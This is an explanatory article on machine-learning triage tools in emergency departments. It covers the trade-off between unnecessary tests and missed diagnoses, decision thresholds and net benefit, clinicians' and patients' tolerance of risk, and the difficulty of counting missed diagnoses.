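# Machine-learning triage in emergency departments: unnecessary tests and missed diagnoses

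## How emergency triage works and the two ways it can fail

Triage is the short first assessment in a hospital emergency department, usually done by a nurse, that decides how soon a clinician will see each patient. Departments need it because patients often arrive faster than rooms and staff become available. Hospitals are now trying out machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past patient records, to help with triage. Some models order a test as soon as triage ends, some recommend an urgency level, and others recommend skipping a test. Each can err by testing people who gain nothing from the test or by missing people who are ill. Nurses and doctors make both errors without models, so their record is the baseline for judging a model's performance.

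### The standard pathway

Suppose a four-year-old girl arrives with a fever and pain when urinating. A triage nurse asks about her symptoms and measures her vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen), which are stable. The nurse writes a short note and gives her an urgency category. She sits in the waiting area with her parents until an assessment room is free, then waits there for a clinician, who examines her and orders a urine test. After a third wait, for the sample and the result, the clinician prescribes treatment and sends her home.

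Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, measured the time between the end of triage and a clinician's order for a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Over the year from July 2018, it averaged 165 minutes across six common tests. The shortest average was 78 minutes, for ultrasound of the testicles, which checks for a twisted testicle losing its blood supply. The longest was 183 minutes, for a urine dipstick. A child who needed a dipstick therefore waited about three hours before anyone ordered a test that the triage nurse could probably have predicted, and then had to wait for the result. These averages come from a single children's hospital, and other departments will have their bottlenecks elsewhere.

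### Acuity levels

The urgency category, or acuity level, commonly runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Most American hospitals assign it with the Emergency Severity Index, which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. The nurse works through four questions in order:

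- Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, in severe pain or in severe distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can decide on discharge, admission or transfer? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
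- Are the vital signs in a dangerous range? For an adult that includes a heart rate above 100 or a blood oxygen reading below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The nurse counts resources by type, so three different blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets and crutches don't count. The girl with the fever is a level 4 if the nurse expects her to need only a laboratory urine test. For stable patients, the acuity level is therefore largely a forecast of how much testing and treatment they will need, which the nurse makes within minutes and without test results.

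The index sets no maximum waiting times, so an American level 3 only determines a patient's place relative to other patients. Each level of the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales has a target maximum wait to see a doctor. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues commonly press triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full, which results in deliberate under-triage.

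### Tests that nurses order at triage

One way to shorten the wait is a medical directive, a standing rule that lets a nurse order a test before a clinician has seen the patient. The result can then be ready at the first consultation.

For suspected heart attacks, triage nurses at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California follow a rule of this kind, which calls for a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 4,534 patients with the type of heart attack that an ECG can identify directly. The median time to the ECG order was under five minutes whether or not the nurse had chosen the right acuity level. The time to order a test for troponin, a blood protein that rises when heart muscle is injured, differed by less than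 a minute between the two groups. Ambulance crews had diagnosed some of these patients before arrival, which partly explains the speed, but the protocol seems to have made a wrong acuity level nearly harmless for this one condition.

Directives are common in adult departments, though nurses can manage only a limited number at a time and apply them unevenly. Children's hospitals use them less, and Singh and colleagues explain that this is because the tests can be invasive and staff fear ordering too many. For example, a small child who can't urinate into a cup on request may need a catheter, a thin tube passed into the bladder.

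### Over-testing and missed diagnosis

Over-testing means doing tests whose expected harm and cost exceed their expected benefit to the patient. For example, if a child has a small bruise on the forearm, no tenderness over the bone and full use of the arm, an X-ray would add radiation to rule out a fracture that the examination has already made very unlikely. A normal result does not by itself make a test unnecessary. After a hard fall, a normal X-ray is useful because it rules out a fracture.

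Testing can cause harms other than radiation. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) lists pain, anxiety, allergic reactions and further tests to follow up incidental findings, which are abnormalities nobody was looking for. Each extra scan also makes other patients wait longer, because it takes up a machine and the time of someone to read it. More testing does not reliably improve accuracy either. Lin and colleagues cite an effort to catch more spinal abscesses, pockets of infection beside the spinal cord, that increased the number of tests without improving diagnosis.

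In a missed diagnosis, the clinician recognises a patient's condition late or not at all. One example is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Earlier research cited in Sax and colleagues' study of delays puts the death rate at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin when the tear is close to the heart. Fewer than half of the dissection patients in the study came in with chest pain as a main complaint, and 30% received a middling acuity level.

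Under-triage differs from a missed diagnosis because an under-triaged patient may still get the right diagnosis later in the visit, but it does delay care. Under-triaged dissection patients waited 46 minutes for a chest scan to be ordered, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients, and spent about an hour longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. For under-triaged patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically. Orders for drugs to lower blood pressure came 33 minutes later, although doctors are still unsure how much those drugs help.

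### How often diagnoses are wrong

*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a systematic review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimates that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. The review covers 279 studies, but this estimate is based on only two. At a Spanish university hospital in 2004, investigators checked the records of 250 discharged patients who had come back within 72 hours and 250 who had not. They found errors in 20% of those who came back and 4% of those who did not. Because so few patients came back, this works out at 4.1% of all discharged patients. At a Swiss university hospital, another team followed 755 admitted patients and found a clinically meaningful change of diagnosis in 12.3%. The 5.7% figure is the average of the 4.1% and 12.3% rates, weighted as if a department admitted about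 one patient in five.

At that rate, 130 million US visits a year would mean more than 7 million errors. The review also estimated that 0.2% of visits lead to a death from misdiagnosis, or 250,000 deaths a year. The main study behind the death rate followed 503 patients in Canada, one of whom died after a late diagnosis of aortic dissection. A single death is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%. Newman-Toker and colleagues narrowed this to a "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, partly because mortality was higher among the misdiagnosed patients in the Swiss study.

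Emergency physicians objected at once. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), nine of their organisations argued that the European hospitals were a poor guide to American ones, because Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none. They also disputed the meaning of "error", arguing that an emergency doctor who rules out the lethal causes of chest pain and admits the patient with "chest pain" as the diagnosis has done the job, even if the ward later finds a specific cause. The review team replied that it had followed the National Academy of Medicine's definition, under which a wrong or late diagnosis counts as an error whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

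Researchers outside the dispute also disagreed. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) quotes Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher unconnected with the Toronto study, complaining of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking". Mark Graber, one of the peer reviewers, thought the team had been honest about which studies it used and how it reached the number.

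The objection about definitions looks stronger, because the Swiss figure measures how often a diagnosis changed, and the Swiss investigators avoided calling every change an error. The Spanish figure is biased in the other direction, because the team relied on charts and could not count errors that were never recorded in them. The 5.7% gives a rough idea of how often emergency diagnoses turn out wrong or incomplete. It is weak evidence of how many of those mistakes American doctors could have avoided, and the evidence for the death toll is even weaker.

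In a newer American study, Lin and colleagues examined 302,837 hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke, heart attack and spinal abscess. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been unrelated to the later illness, so the team subtracted a background rate, which left 3.2%. Rates ranged from 2.1% for bleeding within the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. Deaths within 30 days were slightly more common after a possible miss, at 15.7% against 14.9%. The 3.2% is a share of people admitted with a known disease, while the 5.7% is a share of all visits, so the lower figure does not show that care has improved. The data also come from insurance claims, which are not enough to confirm that the first doctor made a mistake.

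### How often the acuity level is wrong

Much more evidence exists on triage levels. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the level that nurses assigned with the care that patients went on to use, in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. By this test, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, over-triaging patients in 28.9% and under-triaging them in 3.3%.

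Under-triage looks rare in those totals mainly because critical illness is rare. Only 65.9% of patients who turned out to need a critical intervention had received level 1 or 2. Some patients with septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, had received level 3, and some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs had received level 4. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than white patients.

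The over-triage figure overstates nurses' mistakes because the comparison uses hindsight. A patient with a sudden, severe headache who needs only one brain scan counts as over-triaged at level 2, although the nurse had good reason to worry. Sax and colleagues therefore also counted the clearer cases. Patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources made up about 7% of visits, and serious under-triage about 1%. Even at 7%, many patients with minor problems compete with sicker ones for the same rooms. These figures cover only adults and version 4 of the index. For children, the same group has reported wrong levels in about two-thirds of visits.

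### What a triage model receives and how researchers score it

A model that runs at triage can use roughly the same information as the nurse. The Toronto models used age, weight, vital signs, the main symptoms, the acuity level, the date and time, the family's preferred language, the distance from home to hospital and the nurse's free-text note. Software converted the note into standard medical terms, and the models had 6,513 inputs in total. These did not include a clinician's examination or test results, which come after triage.

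Researchers use several measures to describe the accuracy of such models, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a certain condition. It flags 60 patients, and 40 of them have the condition. The other 20 are false positives. The 10 patients who have the condition but are not flagged are false negatives, or misses. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. (The 65.9% from Kaiser Permanente is the sensitivity of nurses using the index.) Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 out of 60, or 67%.

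The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not show how many patients the model will flag, which depends on the risk threshold staff set.

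Hospitals can use these predictions in three ways, and the consequences for a patient the tool misses differ with each. An early-order tool orders a test at triage for the patients it flags and leaves everyone else on the standard pathway. An urgency tool recommends an acuity level, which moves patients up or down the queue. A rule-out tool leads staff to skip a test, procedure or admission for patients it rates as low-risk.

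## How a threshold trades unnecessary tests against missed cases

A triage model predicts each patient's risk, and the hospital chooses the risk threshold at which the model recommends testing. With a lower threshold, the hospital finds more of the patients who are ill but also tests more of those who are not. Unless the model is perfect, no threshold eliminates both missed cases and unnecessary tests, so whoever sets it is deciding, knowingly or not, how many unnecessary tests to accept for each additional case found.

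### The testing threshold

Let C stand for the net harm of testing a healthy person, which includes the pain, radiation and cost of the test and whatever follows from a false alarm. Let B stand for the net benefit of testing a sick person, which is mostly the value of treating the disease in time. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected benefit of testing is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Testing does more good than harm when

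p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary test. If a missed case is 19 times worse, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%. A hospital that tests everyone with a risk above 1 in 1,000 is treating a missed case as 999 times worse than an unnecessary test.

The reasoning goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. Triage models mostly deal with the lower threshold. Its value depends on how reliable and risky the test is, and on how the treatment affects people with and without the disease.

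Suppose, as an invented example, that treatment gives a sick patient 100 units of benefit and a healthy one 5 units of harm, while the test itself does 0.2 units of harm to everyone. The test detects 90% of sick patients and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy ones, and everyone who tests positive is treated. The average net harm of testing a healthy patient, C, is then 20% of 5 plus 0.2, or 1.2. The average net benefit of testing a sick patient, B, is 90% of 100 minus 0.2, or 89.8. Testing does more good than harm when the patient's probability of disease is above C / (B + C), which here is 1.3%. If the test gave false alarms in only 5% of healthy patients, this threshold would fall to 0.5%. Doctors should therefore reserve tests that give many false alarms for patients at higher risk.

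Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, applied the method to acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, including heart attacks) and arrived at a threshold of 2.0%. Much of the harm they considered came from false alarms. They wrote that 25–30% of low-risk patients given a full chest pain work-up had a false positive or unclear stress test, which usually meant admission to hospital and could lead to an invasive examination of the coronary arteries.

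Their program estimated a new patient's risk by searching a database of 14,796 past patients for those who matched on eight features, such as age, sweating and changes on the ECG. For a hypothetical 41-year-old woman, it found 439 matches, four of whom had the condition. Her estimated risk was therefore 0.9%, too low for further testing to do her more good than harm.

Among 7,059 new patients at two American hospitals, the program put 1,670 below the 2% threshold. Within 30 days, 28 of them (1.7%) had an acute coronary syndrome by the study's definition, and three of the 28 died. An older equation put only 244 patients below the threshold, with almost the same rate of missed cases, so a model that separates low risks more finely can spare many more people a work-up. But 1.7% is high for a group in which every patient's risk should be under 2%. The most common profiles in the group had predicted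 risks of 0% or 1%, which suggests that the program underestimated risk and that some of these patients should have been above the threshold. The formula works only if predicted risks match real ones, a property called calibration, which the AUROC does not measure. Kline and Johnson worked part-time for the company that sold the software.

### Net benefit

C / (C + B) settles what to do for one patient. To compare whole models, or two settings of the same model, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the same trade-off into a score:

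Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt/(1 − pt)

TP is the number of sick patients flagged (true positives), FP is the number of healthy patients flagged (false positives), n is the total number of patients, and pt is the threshold probability. The last fraction equals C/B, so it converts unnecessary tests into the same unit as found cases. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false positives cancel out one true positive. A perfect model's score would equal the share of patients who have the disease. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out that the score has no lower limit.

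Suppose 10,000 people visit an emergency department and 200 of them have a certain disease. Staff can run a model at either of two settings. Setting A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the model doesn't flag) of 80%. Setting B has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Test everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 100 | 200 |
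| Sick patients missed | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1,960 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Net benefit at a 1% threshold | 0.0160 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.0077 | 0.0095 | −0.0316 |

At 5%, setting A's 1,960 false positives offset about 103 of the 180 cases it finds, which leaves 77 per 10,000 visits. Setting B is left with 95 of its 100, so B is better even though it misses half of the sick patients. At 1%, A's false positives offset only 20 cases, which leaves about 160, so A is much better.

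The two settings tie at about 4.1%. Moving from B to A finds 80 more sick patients and flags 1,862 more healthy ones, or about 23 for each extra case. If both settings come from one model, these 1,942 people are those with a predicted risk between the two cut-offs, and 4.1% of them are sick. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether a group with a 4.1% risk should have the test.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harms as typically subjective, differing between clinicians and between patients. Analysts therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds to find where each option has the highest net benefit. In the example, testing everyone is best at thresholds below about 0.25%, setting A from there to 4.1%, and setting B from 4.1% to about 50%. A hospital that was sure its threshold lay between 1% and 3% could choose setting A without settling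 on an exact figure.

### What a miss costs in each design

The calculations so far apply when unflagged patients go untested. This is true of only some triage tools, and the right threshold can change several-fold when it isn't.

With an early-order tool, an unflagged patient can still get the test later, so the only benefit of a correct flag is getting the test sooner. Suppose B is 49 times C, which gives a threshold of 2%. If having the test a few hours earlier is worth a tenth of B, the threshold for ordering at triage rises to 1/(1 + 4.9), or 17%. At that threshold, setting A has a net benefit of −0.0220, which is worse than having no tool, while setting B has a net benefit of 0.0080. A high threshold does little harm here because the 100 patients whom setting B misses are no worse off than they were before the hospital installed the tool. The Toronto children's models are early-order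 tools, so their designers could reasonably choose strict thresholds.

The argument relies on the clinician ordering the test later, which may not always happen, and on the delay being fairly harmless. A three-hour delay matters little for a child with a urinary infection, but a twisted testicle or a torn aorta can do much of its damage in that time. For those conditions, most of B comes from testing early, so the threshold should go back down.

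When an urgency tool misses a sick patient, that patient can wait longer than they would have without it. If nurses identified the 200 sick patients in the example with the same sensitivity as Kaiser Permanente nurses had for critically ill adults (65.9%), they would put 132 of them near the front. A tool at setting B would put 100 there, so if staff always followed it, at least 32 patients would lose a place the nurse would have given them. A hospital could prevent this by letting the tool raise the urgency level a nurse assigns but never lower it.

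Raising some patients' urgency levels also causes harm, because it moves everyone else back in the queue. Setting A would move 2,140 of the 10,000 patients, most of them healthy, ahead of the 20 sick patients it missed. The harm of a false positive then falls on other people in the waiting room, and it grows with the number of patients flagged and how crowded the department is. A single value of C, which the net benefit formula needs, therefore fits an urgency tool poorly.

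A rule-out tool is used in a department that already tests everyone in the relevant group, so a patient it misses loses a test they would otherwise have had, along with its full benefit. Suppose a missed case is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, which corresponds to a 1% threshold. Setting B would spare 9,702 healthy people the test but miss 100 cases. Those misses are as bad as 9,900 unnecessary tests, so the hospital would do slightly better to keep testing everyone. The same model at the same setting could still be worth using as an early-order tool.

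The risk of missing a case also depends on how much testing the rule removes. Of the 28 patients whom Kline and colleagues' program wrongly rated as very low-risk, 12 had raised troponin in their first blood sample. A doctor who used the program to skip only the later stress tests would still have seen those results. If a hospital used it at triage to skip the blood test as well, doctors would not see the raised troponin.

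### What doctors and patients say they would accept

To use the formula, someone has to supply the ratio of harms. Researchers have mostly approached this by asking a related question: how large a risk of a missed heart problem would a doctor accept when sending home a patient with chest pain? They usually count major adverse cardiac events within about 30 days, meaning death, a heart attack or a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) asked emergency clinicians this question in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, and most said they would accept only a risk below 1%.

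Later surveys found that many respondents wanted a much lower miss rate. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, repeated the question at a 2018 conference in Las Vegas. Of 509 respondents, 47% would accept no more than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and 29% would accept 1% to 2%. Later that year, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a policy stating that most patients and providers would agree to 1% to 2%. When Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked again at the 2021 conference, the answers had hardly changed, and half of 126 respondents wanted 0.1% or less. Both samples consist of conference-goers who chose to answer, and the second is a small fraction of an audience of 2,187. Samuels and colleagues also suspect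 that the word "missed" made people think of lawsuits.

If these answers are treated as thresholds, they imply that a missed event is between 49 and 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up. The upper end is hard to justify by the patient's interests alone. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable event that contributes to their death. Most people in hospital are much sicker than someone with low-risk chest pain, so the figure can't be used directly as C, but even a small fraction of it would outweigh a 1 in 10,000 risk. Doctors also have their own legal risk to consider, since missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims and unnecessary admissions rarely lead to lawsuits.

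Doctors may not weigh the two harms this way in practice. *ED Protocols Might Add to Liability Exposure of Low-risk Chest Pain* reports a study whose researchers concluded that models of probability and utility do not adequately describe how doctors decide about chest pain. This matters less for software, which needs a numerical threshold regardless of how doctors decide.

The definition of the outcome makes the stated rates harder to interpret. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019), in *Time to Move On*, describe a 65-year-old man with chest pressure on exertion. If he sees a cardiologist and has a catheter examination and a narrowed artery opened the following week, everyone regards his care as good. If an emergency doctor sends him home and he has the same procedure a week later, researchers count a missed event. In one large validation study that Samuels and colleagues cite, such procedures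 made up 58% of the events. A doctor who accepts a 1% risk of an "event" may therefore be accepting less than a 0.5% risk of death or heart attack.

*The threshold model revisited* points out that if the definition of a disease includes the outcomes that treatment should prevent, such as death, the calculation counts those outcomes twice, once in the probability and again in the harm.

The miss rate among patients sent home can also look good simply because the disease is rare. In the worked example, setting B leaves 9,802 patients unflagged, of whom 100 are sick. That is 1.0%, within the range the American emergency physicians' policy allows, although the model has missed half of all cases. Sending home all 10,000 patients without a test would give 2.0%, which still just passes. A hospital can learn little from an acceptable miss rate unless it also knows how common the disease was among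 all its patients. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the protocol for a trial of faster chest pain assessment in Asia, nonetheless cites both the survey answer of under 1% and Kline and colleagues' 2%. The investigators chose a margin of 1.5 percentage points for how much worse the new pathway could be.

*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch general practitioners, is one of the few surveys to ask about both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. For patients without typical symptoms, 71% of respondents chose a maximum acceptable risk of missing an acute coronary syndrome between 0.1% and 1%. Answers varied widely on how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each real case: 26% chose 10 to 25, 21% chose 5 to 10 and 19% chose 25 to 50. Setting A, with about 11 false positives for each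 case it finds, falls within the range chosen by the largest group. The spread suggests that doctors who agree on a tolerable miss rate can still differ several-fold in how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to achieve it.

Patients may weigh the harms differently from emergency staff. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* (2019) reports a survey by the emergency physician Eric Chin and colleagues, who asked people to imagine a family member coming to the emergency department with one of several dangerous conditions. Emergency staff would accept a miss rate of about 1%, doctors from other specialties 0.1%, and patients and relatives practically zero. The lowest two options on the form were 0.1% and less than a millionth of 1%, so anyone who wanted a rate slightly below 0.1% had to choose the lowest option. Chin thinks most patients have no idea how often emergency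 doctors miss these conditions.

Better questions have not produced a consistent threshold. Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, asked 234 patients with lower-risk chest pain at what risk they would rather stay in hospital than go home. The average answer was 1 in 233 when the team presented risks as percentages and 1 in 2,425 when it presented them as frequencies, such as 1 in 1,000. Patients who saw a low risk first chose a lower threshold than those who saw a high risk first, and 59% picked the lowest or highest value offered. The team concluded that this way of measuring preferences does not seem to work.

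Patients' actual choices may be more informative than opinion surveys. The American College of Cardiology's *Chest Pain Choice* (2016) summarises a randomised trial in which some patients with low-risk chest pain used a decision aid with their doctor. Of these patients, 37% entered an observation unit for heart testing, compared with 52% of those given usual care. The summary gives a 0% rate of major cardiac events in both groups, though the trial was too small to detect a difference in safety. Patients who understood their own risk accepted less testing, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for zero misses. A hospital that set its threshold from opinion surveys alone would probably test more people than its informed patients would want.

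### A model that tries to weigh the harm of a miss

Normally, developers train a model to predict risk, and the hospital weighs the harms afterwards, when it picks a threshold. Samadian, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE*, tried to account for harm in the prediction itself. One part of their system predicts the acuity level and another suggests diagnoses.

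The acuity part finds the past patients whose vital signs and main complaint most closely match a new patient's, then averages their acuity levels. If half of the matches were level 2 and half level 3, the expected acuity is 2.5. The team gave this number to standard machine-learning models as an extra input and checked how often the models reproduced the level on record. The data came from 2,501 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019.

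With the extra input, the accuracy of a random forest, which pools many decision trees, rose from 60.5% to 70.5% (P = 0.04). Rounding the average to the nearest level, with no further model, gave 69.0%. A single decision tree improved more, from 46.7% to 59.3%, but its gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.78). The paper's explanation, that single trees are less stable, does not fully account for the difference in P values.

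These results show that similar past patients help to predict an acuity level. They provide little information about harm, because an average acuity level doesn't measure what happens when staff miss something. Suppose one of ten similar patients was a level 1 and the other nine were level 4. The average is 3.7, which rounds to 4, so the one patient who needed life-saving treatment has almost no influence. If a missed level 1 counted as many times worse than an unnecessary promotion, the calculation could favor promoting the new patient. Samadian and colleagues illustrate the system with a 54-year-old who has chest pain and a fast pulse, and they attribute his high rating to the harm of missing a heart attack or a lung clot, but their formula for the acuity part has no term for that harm.

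The team's scoring method doesn't favor caution either, because accuracy counts under-triage and over-triage as equally bad. In the worked example above, a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The system was also trained to predict the triage level already on record, so it would learn to repeat whatever mistakes triage staff had made.

The diagnosis part comes closer to the stated aim. It gives each possible diagnosis an urgency score, multiplies the score by how often the diagnosis occurred among similar patients, and lists the top five. Software produced the urgency scores from the wording of the diagnosis labels, and the team describes them as only a rough guide to severity. The suggested diagnoses were on average 93% similar to the recorded ones. But many of the recorded diagnoses were symptoms, such as abdominal pain (16%) and chest pain (14%), which a system given the patient's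 main complaint can match without diagnosing anything.

The team used only 2,501 of the more than 420,000 visits in the database, partly because the similarity calculations were slow and partly because many diagnosis labels needed cleaning. Nobody has yet tried the system on patients as they arrive.

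## Counting missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests

The worked example assumed that someone knows which 200 of the 10,000 patients are sick. In a real department nobody knows this, because clinicians test only some patients, and those who go home untested have no confirmed diagnosis. A missed diagnosis therefore goes unnoticed unless a later event reveals it.

### Patients who never had the test

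Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises because the patients whose true condition is checked are not a representative sample of those the model assessed. Setting B in the worked example flags 100 of the 200 sick patients and 98 healthy ones. If the hospital tests everyone flagged and a random tenth of the rest, it will find 10 of the 100 missed cases. An analyst who counts only tested patients would calculate a sensitivity of 100 out of 110, or 91%, when the true figure is 50%. Treating all the untested patients as healthy, which is common, gives the same 91%.

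A milder version occurs when patients with a reassuring result get a weaker check than the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the lung arteries. For the other 74, the investigators relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later, so they would have counted a patient whose small clot dissolved by itself as having had no clot.

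The bias is worst when the tool under study also determines who gets checked. *Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms*, a commentary on a study of children with abdominal pain, notes that only 69 of 347 children had an endoscopy. Doctors selected those 69 using the same warning symptoms and stool marker that the study was evaluating. A child whom these criteria wrongly cleared would rarely have had the endoscopy that could reveal the error, so the reported sensitivity of 90.6% is probably too high.

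Statistical corrections for verification bias extrapolate from the few misses that happen to be found. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, varied the number of known misses in one simulated data set from zero to four. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.85.

### Looking for what happens later

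Most studies count missed diagnoses indirectly, through events that tend to follow them. The most common is a return visit that ends in admission, as when a patient with early appendicitis goes home and comes back worse. This count excludes patients who recover despite the missed diagnosis, die at home or go to another hospital.

Many patients who return to an emergency department go to a different hospital. Duseja, Bardach and colleagues (2015), in *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter*, found that 8.2% of adults in six US states returned within three days, and that 32% of those visits were to a different hospital. The proportion varies between departments. Relias Media's *Beware Exposure if ‘Bouncebacks’ Don’t Return to Same ED* describes a study in which adding other hospitals' records raised one department's count of 72-hour returns by 52%. A hospital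 that checks a new model only against its own records could easily miss a third of the returns.

Many return admissions are not misses, either. Sabbatini, Kocher and colleagues (2016), in *In-Hospital Outcomes and Costs Among Patients Hospitalized During a Return Visit*, followed 7.3 million patients sent home from emergency departments in Florida and New York. Of the 86,012 who returned within a week and were admitted, 1.85% died in hospital, compared with 2.48% of patients admitted at their first visit. The team concluded that return admissions may be a poor measure of emergency care. That seems right as a warning against counting every return as an error, but the figures don't show that going home was harmless, because doctors admit the sickest patients at the first visit and the two groups therefore differed from the start. Tsai, Ling and colleagues (2021), in *Inpatient Outcomes Following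 a Return Visit to the Emergency Department*, used records from every hospital in Taiwan and found similar death rates in the two groups after adjustment, though they could not count patients who died after going home.

Counting transfers to intensive care soon after admission identifies a different group, patients whom emergency staff sent to an ordinary ward when they were already very ill or about to become so. This measure leaves out anyone sent home, and it also counts the many patients who deteriorate despite a correct diagnosis.

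Studies of chest pain mostly count deaths and heart attacks within 30 days. Investigators can find these events by telephoning patients or searching death registers, even when the patient never came back. But most diagnostic errors aren't fatal, and most deaths have other causes. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues followed 1,204 Swiss emergency patients for 14 days in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026). Five died, and only one of them had a change of diagnosis, which was unrelated to the death.

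None of these counts measures delay. A child whose urinary infection took three hours longer to diagnose because an early-order tool missed it would probably not appear in any of them.

### Chart review and automatic triggers

Someone has to read the chart to decide whether an event followed from an error. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (Mahajan, White and colleagues, 2025), doctors scored doubtful charts from five American children's emergency departments on a 13-item form. A visit counted as a missed opportunity if the information needed for the right diagnosis was already there, or if an abnormal finding should have prompted more tests. This excludes illnesses that nobody could have recognised yet, whereas counting every changed diagnosis would include them. As in the Spanish study, reviewers can't count errors that left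 no trace in the chart.

Reviewers often disagree about whether a diagnosis was wrong. In the Swiss study by Marcin and colleagues, two emergency doctors judged whether the later diagnosis contradicted the first one. Their agreement on 100 cases was 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found a contradiction in 101 patients (8.4%), but they assumed that the 303 patients with no recorded further care had been correctly diagnosed. Excluding those patients would raise the rate to about 11%.

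Reading every chart is impractical, so researchers use triggers, which are rules that search electronic records for events such as a return admission and pass those charts to reviewers. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025), which the *Journal of Patient Safety* printed in January 2026, covers 124,053 consecutive visits to an American teaching hospital. Three triggers picked out 5,791 of them:

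| Trigger | Visits flagged | PPV for a diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|
| Return and admission within 10 days | 4,159 | 5.2% |
| Move from ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,415 | 8.2% |
| Death within 24 hours of admission | 217 | 6.5% |

Reviewers would have to read between 12 and 19 flagged charts to find one error. The yield was lower in the children's hospitals, where reviewers found 76 missed opportunities in 2,937 flagged records and none among the 112 deaths.

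The 2026 paper also describes six machine-learning models trained to do better. Their PPV ranged from 0% to 16% on test data in which errors were rare, and from 82% to 100% on test data artificially balanced between visits with and without errors. Only the first range is relevant to a hospital, where errors are rare. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90% if half of all visits involve an error, but about 8% if one in a hundred does.

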